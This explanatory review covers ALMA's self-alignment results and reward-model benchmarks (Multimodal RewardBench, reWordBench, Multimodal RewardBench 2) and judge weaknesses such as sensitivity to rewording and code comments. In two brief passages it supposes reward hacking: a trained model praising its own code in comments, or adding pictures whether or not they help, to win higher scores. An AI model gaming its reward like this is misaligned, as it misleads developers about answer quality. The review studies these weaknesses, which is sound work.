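ALMA came very close to Instruct. By GPT-4o's scores, it gained 4.22 points over the base model, 3.94 of them from SFT on the first 5,000 examples. The ten rounds that followed, with their 100 million responses, added the other 0.28, which closed about 90% of the gap to Instruct that remained after SFT. Earlier methods had typically stopped improving after three rounds.

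The researchers got a similar result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. After five feedback rounds, DPO scored 8.16, and the standard method, which keeps only the best response, scored 8.20.

Yasunaga and colleagues concluded that base models "possess sufficient latent knowledge to bootstrap their own alignment process" from a small amount of starting data. They also wrote that human input cannot be eliminated entirely, because the starting data has to be good. They left open which human labels are most valuable and which a model could not replace. They focused on helpfulness and accuracy and left a deeper study of safety to later work.

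### How far the result goes

The experiment covered one small model, and no people graded the final answers. The two graders were also not fully independent, since Wang and colleagues list Armo among the reward models trained on data from GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Armo also guided ALMA's development, so the method could have become tuned to the kinds of answers Armo scores highly. The scores show little sign of this, since ALMA closed about the same share of the gap to Instruct under both graders. But both graders could overrate the same kind of answer, and comparing their scores would not reveal it.

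The 5,000 SFT examples are a bigger problem. The ALMA paper says that its method involves no distillation from external models, meaning that it does not train on their outputs. It contrasts this with work that used finished assistants such as Mixtral-Instruct, which may depend indirectly on extra human annotation. But ALMA's examples came from Daring-Anteater, a dataset that Wang and colleagues created and report to be about 93% synthetic. Mixtral-Instruct and an aligned version of Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-4 340B generated the synthetic data. If ALMA's sample was typical, these two models wrote about 4,650 of the 5,000 examples.

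So ALMA did learn from external aligned models, at the stage that produced most of its improvement. Only the 4,000 judgements are clearly human labels. The human work behind the rest is hard to measure, because Nvidia's assistants also learned largely from synthetic data. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), over 98% of the data Nvidia used to align the released model was synthetic.

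Another experiment in the Nvidia paper suggests that the source of the examples matters. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Llama 3 70B Base on Daring-Anteater and, separately, on Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. The Daring-Anteater model scored 7.96 on MT-Bench, a set of varied conversations, and the Open Assistant model scored 6.75. Daring-Anteater is also the larger set, but the researchers attributed the difference mainly to the quality of its responses. Further training with a reward model raised the Open Assistant model's score to 7.44, still below what the Daring-Anteater model had scored without that training. ALMA might therefore have done worse with 5,000 ordinary human-written examples. Repeating ALMA with such examples would most directly test the claim that the base model needs no help from other assistants.

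After the first stage, all the new responses came from versions of Llama 3 8B, and a judge trained on 4,000 human scores was good enough to improve the model for ten rounds. Five thousand examples are too few to teach a model much science, history or programming, so most of that knowledge must have come from the base model.

Later base models make the claim harder to test. For *Nemotron-H* (2025), Nvidia added 230 billion tokens of synthetic instruction-style data to the first stage of training to make the base models better at following instructions. Assistants such as Qwen2.5 and Mixtral generated this data. If a base model like this needed only a few thousand examples to become a good assistant, that would be partly because it had already learned from other assistants' answers.

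Some developers still prefer to train on data from stronger models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on an Nvidia dataset that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models generated, with questions on mathematics, code and general knowledge. This saves the developer from generating and judging millions of responses, but anyone who distributes a model trained on the dataset has to follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. Data from a developer's own base model would avoid such conditions if the starting examples were also free of them.

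## Multimodal RewardBench and the weaknesses of reward models, 2025 to 2026

ALMA's judge read only text, so its developers could test it on RewardBench. There was no equally broad test for judges of answers about images. Yasunaga and colleagues wrote that existing tests mostly covered general questions about pictures and lacked labels from human experts, so they built Multimodal RewardBench. It contains 5,211 preference triplets, each with an image in the prompt.

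The design of Multimodal RewardBench borrows from two benchmarks that Yasunaga co-wrote, HELM for language models and HEIM for image generators. Both measure many aspects of a model. Multimodal RewardBench likewise evaluates reward models in six areas: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety, and short questions about images.

### Building the triplets

One triplet includes a photograph of a traffic light and the question of how many directions a car stopped there could go when the light turns green. The rejected response gives two, while the chosen response gives three and cites a sign with arrows pointing left, right and straight on. A judge has to notice the sign and read it correctly to pick the right response.

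For general prompts, the researchers had two VLMs, picked at random from six, write one response each. Three annotators then decided whether each response was correct and which was better. If the majority found only one response correct, the pair became a test of correctness. If both were correct or both were wrong, it became a test of preference. The researchers dropped pairs on which the annotators reached no majority or saw no difference.

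At first the annotators often disagreed, sometimes over details such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After they received new instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

The researchers hired specialists at $250 an hour for the knowledge and maths questions, which needed expert review. For each question, one model wrote ten answers with its reasoning, and the researchers kept one with the correct result and one with a wrong result. Taking both from the same model made it harder for a judge to choose by style. Three experts then checked the reasoning behind each correct result. They found flaws so often that the researchers removed 40% of the samples, all of which a judge would have approved if it looked only at the final answer.

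The other triplets, which cover coding, safety and the short questions, use existing labels. They make up 54% of the total, so the paper's description of the benchmark as "expert-annotated" fits less than half of it. In 300 coding items, the chosen response is a document's original code and the rejected one is a model's failed attempt to reproduce it. These may be easier than they look, because a judge could sometimes tell the two apart by style.

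### Results for the models of late 2024

The table shows judge accuracy for five of the eight models that Yasunaga and colleagues tested, in percent.

| Area | Triplets | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 90B | Llama 3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | 62.6 | 63.5 | 62.6 | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| General preference | 654 | 67.8 | 67.7 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 65.8 |
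| Knowledge | 630 | 73.9 | 66.3 | 72.0 | 61.2 | 55.5 |
| Reasoning: maths | 514 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 67.6 | 56.3 | 50.6 |
| Reasoning: coding | 582 | 65.1 | 55.5 | 62.1 | 53.1 | 51.7 |
| Safety: bias | 508 | 76.8 | 94.5 | 74.8 | 52.0 | 20.9 |
| Safety: toxicity | 500 | 60.6 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 51.8 | 50.4 |
| Short questions | 1,200 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 77.1 | 55.8 |
| Overall | 5,211 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 62.4 | 52.4 |

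Claude and Gemini tied overall, but Claude scored almost 10 points higher on code and Gemini almost 18 points higher on bias. A developer who chose between them by overall score could easily have picked the wrong one for the job. The overall score also depends on the mix of questions. The short questions make up nearly a quarter of the benchmark and were the easiest for the top three models, which would have scored only 67% or 68% without them.

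Yasunaga and colleagues stressed that most models struggled with reasoning and safety. But the top three models scored roughly 63% on general correctness, about the same as on coding. This low score is arguably more worrying, because the most basic task of a multimodal judge is to notice when an answer gets a picture wrong.

In the toxicity items, models answer yes or no to whether a meme is mean. With 500 items, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the top three models cannot be ranked. All three did only slightly better than guessing.

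### What the bias items measure

Llama 3.2 11B scored 20.9% on bias, far below chance, which means it consistently preferred the wrong answers. The bias items show a photograph of a person and ask something that a photograph can't settle, such as whether the person is rich or poor. The correct response is always "unclear", so a judge that prefers definite answers will get nearly every item wrong.

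Yasunaga and colleagues suggested that this was U-shaped scaling, in which accuracy falls below chance as models grow and then recovers in the largest ones. They cited *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023), a study that Yasunaga co-wrote on how models of different sizes handle negation. The larger Llama's score of 52.0% fits this account, but two model sizes can show only the rise. Showing the initial fall would require a third, smaller Llama that scored higher than the 11B model.

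The prompt may be a simpler explanation. Its instructions were to choose the assistant that "answers the user's question better" and to consider helpfulness and level of detail, with no mention of social bias. A judge that followed them literally could reasonably prefer "poor" to "unclear".

High scores on the bias items are also hard to interpret. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained small scoring heads to prefer real image captions to altered copies, for example with a red fence changed to a blue one. Although this training did not concern social bias, the head on a 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% on the bias items, while the head on an 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. Li and colleagues traced the difference to answer length, which affected the two heads' scores in opposite directions. Gemini's 94.5% may reflect an ability to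 recognise bias, but a judge could get such a score without that ability. Adding questions that the photograph does answer, so that "unclear" is sometimes wrong, would make the test more informative.

Even then, the safety area would be narrow. It draws on only two datasets, and the researchers lacked suitable data for other topics, such as when a model should refuse a request, so they left them out.

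### Are the judges worse than people?

The paper's introduction states that the judges "fall short of human performance levels". People probably did outperform the judges of 2024, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives a human score to show it. The closest figure is the 75% of correctness verdicts on which all three annotators agreed. If their mistakes were independent, each annotator would have been right about 91% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because deciding whether one answer is correct is a different task from choosing between two.

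The paper also tested only prompted judges. Few reward models with scoring heads were publicly available for images at the time, but many were available for text. In March 2025, Yasunaga was second author of a paper that found a serious weakness in the text models.

### reWordBench: same ranking, different wording

The best text reward models were scoring 95% or more on RewardBench. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores reflected real skill or overfitting to the benchmark's quirks. They altered RewardBench's prompts and responses in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, then evaluated ten leading reward models on the altered versions, seven with scoring heads and three that were judges.

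The table gives accuracy before and after some of the changes for one model of each kind.

| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B (scoring head) | Skywork-Critic 70B (judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrasing | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Lookalike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Swapped answer formats in maths | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| "Bad" comments on correct code, "good" on wrong code | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
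| "Bad" comments on both | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |

The maths result exposes a flaw in RewardBench. The final answer is always in a box in its correct solutions and under a heading in its wrong ones. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the reward models' accuracy fell, so they had been relying partly on the format.

The code comments lowered accuracy the most. They don't affect what a program does, but eight of the ten models fell below 50% when the comments praised the wrong program and criticised the correct one. Adding "bad" to both programs made no difference to the two models in the table, so the models were treating the comments as evidence of quality, not just being confused by them. A model trained with reinforcement learning could exploit this by praising its own code.

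Some of these changes are adversarial, and a developer may never encounter them. Paraphrasing is a fairer test, although Wu and colleagues used a language model to write the paraphrases and checked only a small number by hand. Rewording alone lowered scores by 10 to 16 points, which is large compared with the gaps between top models on a leaderboard. Of the seven models with scoring heads, the one with the highest original score lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

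The researchers then tried to train a sturdier reward model. For each response y with a human score s, they generated a paraphrase y′ and minimised

(r(y) − s)² + α × (r(y) − r(y′))².

The first term pulls the model's score r(y) towards the human score. The second is a regularization term that penalises the model for scoring the paraphrase differently. They set its weight, α, to 10.

On RewardBench's Chat-Hard category, the changes lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 70.6% to 54.1%, and the regularized model's from 66.4% to 57.7%. The regularized model's drop was roughly half as large, as Wu and colleagues reported, but about half of that difference comes from its lower starting score. The regularized model was more accurate than the ordinary one on altered chat and reasoning items, but less accurate on safety items, whether altered or not.

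The method did help with changes that were nothing like paraphrases, and the regularized model led to somewhat better answers despite its lower benchmark score. A Llama 3 70B judge preferred its results in up to 59% of cases, across tests of best-of-64 sampling and of fine-tuning on the selected responses. Judges often favour long answers, so the researchers repeated the comparison on pairs of almost equal length. The regularized model still won 52% to 58% of the time, though these samples had only 100 to 250 pairs each.

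### Multimodal RewardBench 2

Two of Yasunaga's former colleagues at Meta, Luke Zettlemoyer and Marjan Ghazvininejad, continued the multimodal work without him in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025. The benchmark tests judges of models that can produce images as well as text. It has 1,000 pairs of answers for each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing images, writing documents that mix text and pictures, and solving visual problems, sometimes using sketches. The last task includes pairs in which both answers are correct but one rests on bad reasoning, which the first benchmark excluded.

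| Judge | Text to image (%) | Editing (%) | Mixed documents (%) | Visual reasoning (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |

This time the benchmark includes a figure for human performance, which is above 90%. It is high partly because Hu and colleagues removed pairs on which their annotators strongly disagreed or had no clear preference. They also removed easy pairs from the first three tasks. They had nine models judge each pair in both orders, and discarded the pair if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed with each other. This makes the test harder, but it also removes any pair on which nearly all the models made the same mistake.

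The nine models on the panel included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro. Because the filter kept only pairs on which the panel disagreed, it may have lowered the panel members' scores and made Gemini 3 Pro look better by comparison. But the filter can't explain all of Gemini 3 Pro's lead, which was largest in visual reasoning, where the researchers did not use the filter.

Judges strongly favoured answers with pictures. In visual reasoning, GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when the better answer included an image and the worse one was only text, but 38.9% of the time when the text-only answer was better. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) shows that each figure rests on only about 150 pairs, but a gap of 49 points is far too large to be chance. Gemini 3 Pro had a gap of about 18 points. A model trained with such a judge could learn to add pictures whether or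 not they helped.

Judges were also less accurate when comparing two outputs from the same model. On text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.4% when one model had made both images and 79.7% when two different models had. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning usually compare outputs from a single model, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

### Later scores

*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on the original benchmark of 82.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 64.6% for GPT-5, and 82.2% for R1-Reward, a reward model with only 7 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement of about 9% over the previous best on this benchmark, and 80.5% across three multimodal benchmarks together.

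These scores are only loosely comparable with those from 2025. The licence for the toxicity memes did not allow Meta to release them, so outside researchers have only 4,711 triplets. Li and colleagues recalculated Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on this public version using the same answers, and it rose from 72.0% to 73.4%. GPT-5 scored 7 points below the older GPT-4o's original result, even though it easily beat GPT-4o on Multimodal RewardBench 2. A difference in prompts or settings is a more likely cause than a real decline.

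Gemini 3 Pro has the highest of these scores on Multimodal RewardBench 2, at 76.3%. The comparisons on both benchmarks exclude the newest models of late 2026, which may do better.

### Does accuracy predict better models?

Hu and colleagues tested whether more accurate judges choose better responses. They had seven judges pick the best of eight responses on four other benchmarks and compared the results with the judges' scores on Multimodal RewardBench 2. The correlation was above 0.8 for every task and model. When GPT-5 chose among GPT-4o's responses, GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a test of visual reasoning, rose from 32% to 45%.

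Li and colleagues found no such relationship among their scoring heads. Two heads trained on different sets of altered captions scored 59.7% and 60.3% on Multimodal RewardBench without the safety items. On another benchmark's test of spotting invented details, the same heads scored 72.0% and 78.4%. Differences in benchmark accuracy also did not predict which heads would choose better responses in best-of-16 sampling.

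They then trained a head on mistakes made by the model whose responses it would judge. The labels came from automatic checks. About 70% of the training pairs matched a correct answer with a wrong one, and the rest came from checking captions for objects that were not in the picture. When the head chose among 16 captions, the share that mentioned such objects was 5.1 percentage points lower than in the model's ordinary output. But the head scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, a similar multimodal test, while two of the earlier heads had scored 66.9% and 68.2%.

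The two results are compatible. Hu and colleagues compared prompted judges of widely different ability, which a good benchmark should be able to separate. Li and colleagues compared specialised heads with different strengths, some of which had nearly equal scores. A benchmark can therefore help a developer rule out a weak judge but still be a poor way to choose between two decent ones.

There is less evidence about full training. Yang and colleagues built two reward models from the same VLM, one that reads all the candidate responses together and one that scores each separately. The joint model averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks and the separate model 54.0%. In reinforcement learning, joint scoring gave steady improvement, while training with separate scores often failed to converge. This is consistent with the idea that more accurate reward models lead to better training, but the two models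 also differed in design, so accuracy may not be the reason. For text, however, *RewardEval* describes progress in evaluating reward models that has not led to matching gains when developers use them.

Li and colleagues recommend that developers test how well a reward model picks the best of their own model's responses. This takes more work than looking up a score, and developers still need a trustworthy way to decide which response is best.
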